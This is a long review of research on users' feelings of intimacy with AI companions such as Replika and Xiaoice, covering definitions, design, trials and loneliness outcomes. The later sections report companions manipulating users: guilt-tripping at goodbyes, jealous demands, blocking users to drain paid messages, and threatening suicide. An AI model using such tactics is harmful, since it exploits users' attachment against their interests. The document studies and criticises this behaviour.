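# Pseudo-intimacy between users and emotional AI companions

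## What is pseudo-intimacy with an AI, and is "pseudo" the right word?

Pseudo-intimacy is a person's feeling of mutual closeness with an AI that responds as if it cared. Scholars who use the term say the AI has no concern for the person. Jie Wu, a communication scholar at Renmin University of China, argued in 2024 that this is a new kind of relationship. Writers in India and China have since narrowed the idea to chatbots that people treat as friends or lovers.

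Emotional AI is software that detects, responds to or simulates human emotion. The research field behind it, affective computing, takes its name from a 1995 report by Rosalind Picard of MIT, who defined it as computing that relates to emotion, arises from it or deliberately influences it. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) describes AI companions as systems that sustain a social relationship through memory, personalization and emotionally responsive talk. Replika and Xiaoice are well-known examples, but people can also use a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT as a companion.

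Most discussions of these bonds begin with the parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with a media figure who does not know the person exists. Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the concept in a 1956 essay in *Psychiatry*, based on observations of radio and television personalities rather than experiments. AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction* describes a typical case, in which a viewer talks back to a nightly news anchor, misses the anchor during vacations and may grieve when the anchor retires.

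### Wu's argument

In *Social and ethical impact of emotional AI advancement*, Wu (2024) argues that people need intimacy and readily see human traits in things that are not human (anthropomorphism). Wu describes this need as the "initial driving force" of the new bond between user and AI, and emotional AI as an "external factor" that awakens the need and partly satisfies it.

The user then projects feelings and an ideal self onto the platform, which immediately returns an emotional reply. The user reacts to the reply, and the cycle repeats like the reflections in an "infinite mirror". Wu draws here on the sociologist Charles Horton Cooley, who held that people form a picture of themselves from how others seem to see them. Users might grow fond of earlier platforms, but the fondness was one-way, and the only feedback was data on usage and satisfaction.

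Wu says the bond has gone beyond the parasocial because emotional AI replies to its users, whereas a television viewer gets no answer. For Wu, the authenticity of the other party used to be the clearest boundary between using a computer and dealing with a person, and that boundary has now broken. Wu calls the result pseudo-intimacy, a "new paradigm" of human interaction that exists alongside face-to-face relationships.

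Relationships with AI companions and relationships with people affect each other because they share one social world. Wu grants that a bond with an AI can enrich a person's social life and ease loneliness. But it can also weaken social skills and crowd out more meaningful contact, since the platform lacks people's inborn capacity for empathy. Without the nonverbal cues of a face-to-face meeting, users may also read too much into a few words.

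Wu's article is an opinion piece with no new data, as Wu acknowledges, so each step of the argument is only as strong as the literature it cites. Some of the claims are also hard to reconcile. Wu writes in one passage that users form relationships with computers that are "more satisfying than face-to-face ones", but describes the satisfaction as partial everywhere else. The subject is broader than later citations might suggest, since Wu writes about algorithmic platforms in general and names neither Replika nor Xiaoice. Wu describes pseudo-intimacy as an important supplement to existing forms of human interaction and supports developing emotional AI further, provided that ethical safeguards such as privacy protection come with it.

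### Responding and caring

Wu calls the exchange between user and platform "bidirectional" and later writes that true reciprocal emotional communication has yet to be realized. These claims are consistent because responding doesn't require caring. A chatbot responds in the ordinary sense that its next sentence depends on what the user has just typed and, if it has a memory, on what the user typed last month. It can do this without the user's welfare mattering to it. Reciprocity also requires each side to be affected by the other. An exchange in which only one party has anything at stake can therefore be bidirectional without being reciprocal.

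Almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) described a chatbot's empathy as programmed to imitate human empathy, and one distinguished displaying empathy from having it. Most placed the difference in what the study calls resonating and caring, where caring requires real inner concern for another person. *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), a study of human-AI romance, reports a special type of reciprocity between users and their AI partners, but warns that users' perception of it does not amount to consciousness or mutuality on the AI's side.

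The same distinction helps in assessing Wu's claim that the bond is no longer parasocial, which other researchers dispute. Wu has a point that Horton and Wohl's concept has no place for a figure that answers, but offers no reason to think that answering changes what the figure feels for the user. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a benchmark for how chatbots behave when users seek companionship, keeps the older concept. The paper describes a chatbot as creating an illusion of two-way communication while the parasocial asymmetry remains. "Illusion" seems too strong for the communication, which does go both ways, though it suits the concern the chatbot expresses. *From Para-social Interaction to Attachment* (Wu Yan, Geng and Zhou, 2025; a different Wu) treats the parasocial as a stage. In its model, people first use an AI as a tool, then interact with it socially while remaining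 aware that it is not human, and may end up attached to it as a "significant other". Namvarpour and colleagues find no settled category in the literature and note that some researchers avoid deciding whether the interaction is a relationship.

Wu also leaves it unclear why reciprocity is missing. The word "yet" and the discussion of technical and ethical obstacles suggest a limit that engineers might one day remove. But Wu writes that only human beings are truly emotional animals, which would rule out reciprocity for any machine. "Pseudo" could therefore apply just to today's products, or to every AI companion that anyone could ever build.

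### Narrower definitions

*Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy* (Babu, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the second reading. It defines pseudo-intimacy as a "simulated experience of mutual emotional connection" with a machine, in which the user senses give-and-take but the machine has no real empathic concern. The paper holds that such concern requires consciousness and ethical responsibility, and states without argument that AI has neither. The definition's wording is slightly off, because the software simulates its own half of the connection, not the user's experience.

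They then distinguish the term from related ones. Parasocial attachment is one-sided, whereas pseudo-intimacy is interactive and seems reciprocal. Anthropomorphism is broader, since someone can attribute moods to a car without thinking the car is fond of them. Pseudo-intimacy involves projecting not only human qualities but also a relationship onto the machine. Babu and colleagues add two more concepts, emotional solipsism and authenticity, and propose ways to study all three.

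| Concept | Definition in Babu and colleagues | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-intimacy | Felt mutual connection with an AI that has no empathic concern | Self-reported reciprocity; amount of self-disclosure; depth of engagement; language analysis of chats |
| Emotional solipsism | A closed loop in which the user's needs dominate and the AI never asserts limits or asks for anything back | Coding of conflict avoidance; surveys of what users expect from relationships; empathy tasks after long AI use |
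| Authenticity | Mutual responsiveness that includes rupture and repair, that is, falling out and making up | Turn-taking; cycles of rupture and repair; willingness to take in the other's perspective; ratio of social contact outside the platform |

The instruments in the first row measure intimacy, but they can't distinguish a chatbot from a best friend, because a person could report high reciprocity and a great deal of self-disclosure with either. The researchers call the intimacy "pseudo" because of a judgment about machines that they made before measuring anything. The authenticity measures come closer to distinguishing the two, but Babu and colleagues concede that this concept needs more theoretical work before anyone can measure it fully. They also present the possible harms, dependence and the displacement of human ties, as testable predictions rather than established outcomes.

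The 2025 definition shares vocabulary with Wu's, but it begins "We define" and cites no source. The paper cites Wu three times on other points: AI that presents itself as emotionally attuned, when pseudo-intimacy becomes harmful, and the companies' commercial interests. Its definition also treats pseudo-intimacy mainly as a possible substitute for human interaction, whereas Wu treats it as a supplement.

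The term has also entered Chinese legal scholarship. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"), an article in the journal of China University of Political Science and Law, compares Chinese and American rules for AI companions. Xin's main term is 人造亲密, "artificial intimacy", with a reference to Rob Brooks's 2021 book of that name. Xin also uses 伪亲密关系, "pseudo-intimate relationship", arguing that an AI has no embodied experience of dealing with people, so its replies are an algorithm's way of pleasing the user and fall short of real empathy. Xin concludes that the intimacy that grows from these replies is in substance pseudo-intimacy. 人造 means "man-made" and is neutral about quality, while 伪 means "false". Xin credits 伪亲密关系 and 情感唯我论, "emotional solipsism", to Babu and colleagues in southern India, although Wu, a scholar in Beijing, had already put forward the first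 term in English.

### The case against "pseudo"

Research on human relationships raises a serious objection to the word "pseudo". In 1988 the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed a model of intimacy as a process. *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) explains that one person reveals something personal, the other responds, and the first interprets the response. Intimacy follows if the speaker takes the response to be understanding (it captures the speaker's situation), validating (it confirms the speaker as accepted and valued) and caring (it shows affection and concern). Reis and Shaver give the speaker's interpretation more weight than either the disclosure or the listener's actual response. By this logic, a listener who feels nothing but comes across as warm should produce a good deal of intimacy.

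Laurenceau and colleagues tested the model with diaries. In their first study, 69 students spent a week recording every social interaction of ten minutes or more, which yielded 1,494 one-to-one encounters. For each, they rated how much each person had disclosed, how accepted they felt and how intimate the encounter was. Both kinds of disclosure contributed to intimacy, and perceived responsiveness accounted for part of the link. A second, two-week study found that disclosing emotions predicted intimacy better than disclosing facts. All the ratings came from the person keeping the diary, so the results would have looked the same if some partners had convincingly faked their interest.

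Reis later helped test the idea on a machine. In *What robots can teach us about intimacy* (Birnbaum, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2016), 102 students told a current problem to a faceless desktop robot about 28 centimeters tall. For half of them, the robot nodded, swayed and displayed lines such as "You must have gone through a very difficult time"; for the others, it sat still and only asked them to go on. Students found the responsive robot more appealing, leaned toward it and smiled at it more, and were keener to have it with them in stressful situations. In a second study, people who had talked to the responsive robot also saw themselves more favorably during a later stressful task. The experiment shows that people can take comfort from responsiveness they attribute to a machine, though not what robots could do unaided in 2016, because a hidden operator picked the lines from a stock of phrases.

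Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports two experiments by Alessia Telari, Alessandro Gabbiadini and Paolo Riva with 163 and 158 people in Italy. In the first, people felt closer to a chatbot instructed to be warm than to a factual one after chatting for eight minutes. In the second, deep questions increased closeness only indirectly. They led people to disclose more, which made the chatbot seem more responsive, and this perceived responsiveness was associated with a stronger sense of connection. This sequence matches Reis and Shaver's model. The participants were mostly young adults and each had a single short chat, so the experiments help explain how a feeling of closeness starts but provide little evidence about bonds that last for years.

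If the model's definition of intimacy is right, users of AI companions have real intimacy. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that intimacy need not be reciprocated in the conventional sense, and it prefers a definition that does not presuppose that bonds with non-human partners are inferior. The feeling also does not depend on users being mistaken about what the AI is. Namvarpour and colleagues analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had labeled relevant to teenagers, and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation or grief. Perceived reciprocity seems to work much like a perspective drawing, which still looks deep to someone who knows the paper is flat.

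Defenders of "pseudo" can accept all of this and reply that intimacy also needs a partner who can be hurt, disagree and make up. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) compares human-chatbot interactions with findings from five decades of research on close relationships. The user and chatbot influence each other and talk often about many things, and users feel supported. But a chatbot makes only superficial requests of its user, so the user never gets the benefits of negotiating with a partner or making sacrifices for one. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot*, a study of YouTube discussions, cites related arguments from other scholars that only one party to the bond has a will of its own or can come to genuine harm, and that a machine's loyalty means less because it cannot choose to leave. A user who snaps at a companion may feel guilty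 but, unlike someone who snaps at a friend, has not put the relationship at risk and has nobody to make up with.

Reis and Shaver's model also gives this reply some support. In the full version, two people take turns as the listener, and mutual intimacy grows as each comes to be known and valued by the other. An AI companion can stay in the listener's role indefinitely, but if it has no inner life, the user can never properly take a turn as its listener, because there is no one to get to know.

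The disagreement over "pseudo" is largely about whether intimacy is a feeling in one person or a relation between two. The word is wrong for the feeling, because the closeness is as real as any other, and it encourages people to treat users as deluded when most of them know quite well what they are talking to. It is defensible as a claim that the intimacy isn't mutual, provided that present-day AI has no concern for anyone, which most writers who use the term assume. "Artificial intimacy" avoids the insult but doesn't specify what is missing.

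### A definition without "pseudo"

In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop the prefix "pseudo" but keep much of the criticism behind it. They interviewed 30 people in romantic or intimate relationships with AI partners, recruited mainly through rednote, a Chinese social platform. They define human-AI intimacy as a closed, self-referential loop in which the technology is both the medium and the object of affection. In an online friendship, the technology only connects two people, and in a parasocial bond, the other party does not respond. An AI partner does respond, and they call the interaction reciprocal. For them, it differs from human love in the source of its friction. Two people clash because each has an independent will, while an AI partner may also resist, but within a setting that the user has configured or allowed.

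On this account, the AI acts as a resonant chamber, and the "AI Amplifier Effect" is the loop's tendency to intensify whatever psychological course the user was already on, whether toward recovery or avoidance. This claim is more balanced than that of Babu and colleagues, since emotional solipsism describes only decline. The interviews also don't fit well with the definition of solipsism, which requires a companion that never asserts limits or needs, because some of these companions did. One woman said her AI partner demanded commitments from her and that she often found herself apologizing to him.

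Pang and colleagues say that the bonds are real love within the user's experience. They appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. But by that standard, the AI's love would be real only if something inside the AI played the role of love, and the interviews could not show that. Most participants denied that the AI had a will of its own, yet all of them felt loved. The second finding is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers admitted only people with an ongoing intimate relationship with an AI, which excluded anyone who had tried a companion and felt nothing. The lead researchers disclose that they belong to the community they studied, and two of them had experimented with AI intimacy themselves.

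The word "closed" is harder to accept. If a companion's resistance counts as part of the user's own loop whenever the user permitted it, very little that a companion does could count against the theory. Interviewees also described an intrusion they had neither configured nor wanted, when the company changed the model. One called it "a murder". The company is therefore part of the loop too, and it has commercial reasons for shaping what the companion says.

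## How do AI companions produce a feeling of closeness?

### Xiaoice

Microsoft wanted people to form long-term emotional connections with Xiaoice, a chatbot it launched in China in May 2014, years before large language models. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) is the engineers' own account of how it worked. The Chinese version had the persona of an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, affectionate and funny. The engineers chose this persona after analyzing millions of users' conversations, because most of the users they considered desirable (no swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests) were young women.

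One example follows a message through Xiaoice's system. A 25-year-old salesman is nervous about a company singing competition. The chat has turned to Ashin, a singer whom Xiaoice has called its idol, and he types, "You like Ashin that much, huh?"

The software first replaces words such as "him" with names so that the message makes sense on its own. This message already names Ashin. A set of classifiers then fills in a kind of form about the user, which the engineers call the query empathy vector. Here it records the topic (music, Ashin), the intent (a request), the mood (sad and nervous before, now neutral) and the man's opinion of the topic (neutral), along with his age, sex, job, interests and personality. A second form, the response empathy vector, specifies that the reply should stay on the topic, give information, sound happy and positive, and suit the 18-year-old.

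Xiaoice next gathers candidate replies from three places. It retrieves up to 400 from a database of past exchanges, a neural network writes up to 20 more, and another search finds up to 400 sentences from lectures and news reports. A ranking program scores each candidate on how well it fits the message, the whole conversation and the second form, and the system picks a high scorer at random. The salesman was sent "Why not? You don't like him?", which returns the question to him. Much of this warmth was reused, since 70% of Xiaoice's replies came from its own earlier conversations.

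The ranking program learned from replies that labelers had marked 0, 1 or 2. A 0 meant that the reply would probably end the conversation, and a 2 meant that it was empathetic, suited the persona and would probably keep the conversation going. When a user had a stomach ache, a reply asking about drinking hot water got a 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" got a 2. Because the scale combined empathy and longer conversation in one score, the program could not learn to tell them apart.

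Xiaoice's engineers judged it by the number of conversation turns per session, averaged over one to six months. They argue that a chatbot can't keep a high average over that long by prolonging chats with bland questions, because people stop coming back. The average rose from 5 turns in 2014 to 23 in 2016, compared with 9 for conversations between people in the engineers' own study. By July 2018 Xiaoice had 660 million users, counting everyone who had subscribed. The longest recorded text conversation lasted 7,151 turns and more than 29 hours, and the engineers limited sessions to 30 minutes to protect users' health.

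The empathy component doesn't explain the long sessions. The average had already reached 23 turns per session two years before Microsoft released the component in July 2018, and session length did not change significantly when it was tested on the social network Weibo. The number of active users in the test grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, so reading the user's mood may have brought people back without keeping them longer. Turns per session is also a poor measure of companionship, because it can be as high for a user who can't stop as for one who feels better.

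Microsoft spun Xiaoice off as a separate company in 2020.

### What language models changed

A large language model writes a new reply each time, so it can keep up almost any conversation in almost any character. Replika's makers market it as an "AI friend to do life with" and, according to Singapore Management University, claim more than 42 million users. Four features of companions like it matter most for closeness: a stable persona, long-term memory, training on human approval and simulated self-disclosure.

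A companion's persona is usually a description of its character that the model receives along with the conversation, so the user meets the same "person" each day. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality.

Memory also contributes to the feeling of closeness. The software stores notes on past conversations and supplies them to the model, so a later reply can include a question about how the user's exam went. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One, a 21-year-old woman, said her Replika kept records and adapted to her, and that she found it more endearing the more it learned. When she worried about dying alone with her cats, it replied that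 she would meet plenty of people, and added, "you have me." She said that was when it went from being more like a tool to more like a person.

Self-disclosure normally invites disclosure in return, and a language model can keep producing personal disclosures even though it has nothing real to disclose. An autistic man told Chen and Hiniker that whenever he described problems with his family, his companion on the app Kindroid replied that its own family had hated its autism. "We can relate to each other because of that," he said. Another participant was traveling alone when her companion recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant, which she later found. The companion said it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She knew the story was made up but still felt less lonely.

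Users can also come to feel needed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers a study in which Laestadius and colleagues analyzed Replika users' forum posts and found signs of emotional dependence. They named several things that may encourage it, including Replika's human-like appearance and the intense needs and demands it expresses.

Developers also train general-purpose chatbots on human approval. People compare or rate replies, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. If raters like warmth and agreement, the model becomes warmer and more agreeable, even if no one intended to build a companion.

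*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labeled it as human. Knowing that the partner is a machine evidently weakens the effect.

### Turning the warmth up and down

Interviews can't establish which features create the bond, because users experience them all at once. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials that varied some of these features separately, using Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal workings anyone can modify.

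Such a model converts text into long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers before it produces its next word. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and personal, the other reserved, and used them to learn another list of numbers, called the steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's numbers at one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. The internal activity *h* at that layer becomes *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose, which sets how much of the vector is added or subtracted. Relationship-seeking here means humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

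Participants can persuade a chatbot to drop a written instruction to be friendly, though using one would have been simpler than steering the model. In simulated tests, a request to change style moved instructed models by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, but strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race. Each was randomly assigned one of five versions of the model (λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to talk to a model with or without notes on their earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

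| Outcome in the four-week trial | Warm versions compared with cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
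| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional and social health after four weeks | No significant difference |

These figures compare warm versions with deliberately cold ones, so they probably overstate the gap between a warm companion and an ordinary chatbot. Engagement and attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5 and fell at 1, where people seem to have found the friendliness excessive. The location of the peak is approximate because only five doses were tested, but it matters commercially because models are moving towards it. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found them becoming more relationship-seeking each year. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28.

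The appeal of the warm versions faded. Their lead in engagement over the cold versions fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, partly because people came to find the cold versions more engaging. Participants also felt less understood over time, and this decline was fastest with the warm versions. Yet they became sadder at the end of each week's conversations, again most with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking and wanting, a pattern also seen in addiction research. But most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI altogether, and some of it may be ordinary regret that a pleasant, paid routine was ending.

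To check the questionnaires against behavior, the researchers let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version but also frequent with the coldest one, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. This test is stronger evidence that repeated contact builds attachment than that warmth does.

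The researchers also sorted participants into four groups by whether their wanting and liking of the AI rose or fell over time. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Some people would land in each group by chance, so the comparison between versions of the AI is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. When warm versions were combined with personal conversations, as they are in a companion app, it was about one more for every 11.

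People clearly noticed the AI's memory, but it didn't affect how engaging they found the AI and only slightly affected whether they saw it as a friend. Even without memory, the warm versions gave people a stronger impression that the AI remembered them. The Replika user who credited her companion's records may therefore have been responding partly to its warmth. Four weeks of short chats may also be too little for shared history to matter.

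In the trial, none of this measurably improved people's lives. The warm versions did lift mood slightly after a conversation, but the effect shrank over the weeks. People who discussed personal matters for the month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy group had improved and the personal group had not changed, but people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

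The trial's participants hadn't sought a companion, and people who do may bond more strongly or benefit more. The trial is most useful as a lesson about training, because developers usually collect ratings after brief exchanges, when a warm model has its greatest advantage. A company that trains on those ratings will overestimate how much its users will like the model a month later.

### Making it hard to leave

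Companies also have a reason to prolong the bond once it exists. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined what companion apps send when a user says goodbye. They had a GPT model play the user on six apps, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then sign off. They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. These included implying that leaving would hurt the companion, pressing the user with questions and ignoring the goodbye. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they don't depend on a long relationship. Because software played the user, this part of the research doesn't show whether the tactics make people stay.

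Leaving an AI companion for good can be hard. Character.AI showed people deleting their accounts a message warning that they would lose "the love we shared", according to Neuroscience News. A woman who used Replika told Chen and Hiniker that her farewell conversation made her doubt her decision to delete the app. When she logged in again several years later, the chatbot told her that it had missed her.

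In other interviews, users described companions that escalated the relationship well before any break-up. One participant's romance began when the companion added thanks to "my human partner" at the end of an essay. Another companion kept asking a woman whether she really loved it, no matter how often she swore that she did. A third sent notifications to a user while she was visiting her real boyfriend, asking why she was with someone else. Such demands are further counterexamples to emotional solipsism. In the worst case, a 21-year-old tried to leave a possessive Character.AI companion and it threatened to kill itself. She said the threat frightened her even though she knew the companion was not a real person.

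Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and maintain relationships. They conclude that companies design companions to keep users. Their evidence is stronger on how the companions behave than on what the companies intended. The companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book, and a language model will act out jealousy if the role calls for it. Several participants used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which may ask follow-up questions in any kind of conversation. Companies are still responsible for behavior they leave in place, but badly supervised role-play calls for a different remedy from a deliberate sales technique.

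The link to money is clearer on BIMOBIMO, another companion app. A 23-year-old woman said her AI boyfriend would block her during arguments. Having to win him back used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay for more. XingYe, a Chinese companion app, has borrowed more openly from mobile games, with random draws for collectible character cards. Rewards like these give people a reason to return that has little to do with how close they feel.

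### How strong is the bond?

People often rate their relationships with AI companions very highly. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. *The Imitation of Intimacy* (Masterson, Ye and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2026) surveyed 150 people in long-distance, in-person or chatbot relationships. People in chatbot relationships were about as satisfied as those with human partners, and intimacy helped predict their satisfaction. But the survey was done once and covered only current relationships. This probably makes chatbots look better by comparison, because users can delete a disappointing companion in a minute, while an unhappy couple may stay together for years.

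Satisfaction is also different from attachment, which psychologists define more strictly. *Human-AI attachment* explains that an attachment figure is someone a person seeks out in distress (a safe haven) and whose support gives them the confidence to explore (a secure base). Separation from that figure causes distress. Kirk and colleagues measured a mild form of separation distress, and many users clearly turn to companions for comfort. Evidence of a secure base is harder to find, because it would have to show that people explore more when they have a companion's support.

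*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The review concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the 12 studies it examined do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. The reviewers instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement. This fits the survey that Kirk and colleagues conducted before their main trial, in which a third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

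*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out that addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis. Researchers adapt criteria from gaming or internet use, and their results depend heavily on the threshold they choose. One study in the scoping review of mental health harms classed 76% of 1,000 chatbot users as lightly to moderately dependent, but that figure probably reflects the questionnaire more than the users.

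Individual accounts can still be alarming. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a second paper from the same 16 interviews, Chen and Hiniker report that participants said the relationship felt like a drug they could not quit. Participants also said it improved their well-being and helped them learn new social skills. A diagnosis of addiction would require lasting harm or impaired functioning. A strong reluctance to leave does not establish either, especially when the product has sent messages begging the user to stay.

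## Do AI companions displace human relationships?

Warnings about displacement usually combine two claims. The first is that people spend hours with a companion that they would otherwise have spent with each other. The second is that people who get used to constant affirmation become worse at dealing with friends and partners who disagree with them or need something from them. Wu predicted both, and Babu and colleagues presented the displacement of human ties as a prediction to test. Either claim could be true without the other. A night worker who chats with a companion while her friends are asleep loses no time with them, but she may still become less patient with them.

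To show that companions take time away from human relationships, researchers would have to record how much time users spend with other people before and after they start using one, and compare these users with similar people who never start. Ideally, they would assign the companions at random. To show a loss of social skill, they would have to look at how users treat other people, such as whether they apologize after a quarrel or tolerate criticism.

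A correlation between companion use and loneliness doesn't show whether companions displace human relationships. Lonely people have a reason to download a companion, so the correlation would appear even if the app had no effect on them. Loneliness is also a feeling, usually defined as the gap between the contact people have and the contact they want. A companion could shrink that gap by making its users want less human contact, in which case they would feel less lonely while seeing less of their friends.

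A general decline in human contact isn't good evidence that AI companions displace human relationships, because the decline began before ChatGPT existed. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis by Valeria Pfeifer of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words they spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, a total drop of 28%.

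### Short-term relief

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence in favor of companions. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 34 to 27 among those who talked to the chatbot and from 38 to 31 among those who talked to a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The human partners were strangers, other online workers whom the software had picked at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot reduces loneliness as much as a friend does.

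In a second experiment, 314 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness dropped by about 6 points on average during a session. It also declined gradually over the week, but it declined at least as fast among the 362 people in the control group, who only answered a few questions about loneliness each day. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that these daily check-ins may have felt caring in themselves. Because the control group improved too, the decline over the week cannot be credited to the chatbot. The published version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) accordingly describes the reductions as "momentary".

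In another experiment by the same team, a caring companion reduced loneliness by about 9 points, compared with 2 for an unemotional assistant built on the same language model. The difference depended mostly on whether people felt heard.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether the relief lasts by randomly assigning 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a reduction of about 9%. Chatting with Sam did no better than journaling. Li (2025), *A random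 human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, notes that the team registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result later.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, so the chatbot did help in the moment. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a chat, whereas the UBC team measured it on day 15. The comparison also matters, because a chatbot seems much more effective when compared with 15 minutes of doing nothing than with writing a sentence in a diary.

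Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return it when talking to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, suspects that people feel less lonely when they can also give support, which fits the objection that users never get to be the companion's listener. A simpler possibility is that students felt less lonely because they might meet their partner, a fellow first-year student, and make a new friend on campus.

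The researchers point out that the trial provides no evidence that chatbots harm relationships. Two other experiments looked for such harm more directly. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either talked to a companion or played word games for ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the companion had made no significant overall difference to their social health or relationships. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and measured how much they socialized with real people. It found no significant differences between text and voice chatbots or between personal and impersonal conversations. But it compared only kinds of chatbot use, so it can't show what would have happened without a chatbot. The trials by Kirk and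 colleagues also found no measurable change in social health after a month.

Ten minutes a day could hardly displace a social life, however. The people at risk are those who spend hours a day with a companion, and researchers can't easily assign anyone to use one that much.

### Heavy users at one point in time

To study such people, researchers have to rely on existing users. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the results in 2026. According to the paper, 237 participants also donated their chats, though Stanford's news article, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, gives the number as 244.

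Only 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Users who came mainly for companionship had lower well-being than others who used chatbots equally intensively, apparently by about half a point on a seven-point scale (coefficient −0.48). People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason. The coefficient of −0.03 implies a difference of about three percentage points between a person with an average-sized network and one whose network was one standard deviation smaller.

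Among people who used chatbots mainly for purposes other than companionship, those more willing to share personal things had slightly higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.08), but the association was negative for companionship users, whose coefficient was 0.38 lower, or about −0.30. This difference was significant only when the researchers classified users by their stated main reason for using chatbots, not when they used people's own descriptions of the relationship.

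More intensive use generally went with higher well-being, but heavy and light companionship users had about the same well-being (0.30 − 0.31 ≈ 0). The paper describes this result as a stronger negative association between companionship and well-being among intensive users, which is correct but easy to misread as showing that heavy companionship users were worse off than light ones.

This cross-sectional study measured users only once, so it can't establish whether chatbot companionship or low well-being came first. Companionship with a chatbot may lower well-being, or unhappy people may look for companionship and confide more when they find it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both explanations. Stanford's news article, however, states that users with limited networks felt lonelier "after" seeking support from chatbots, which a single survey can't show.

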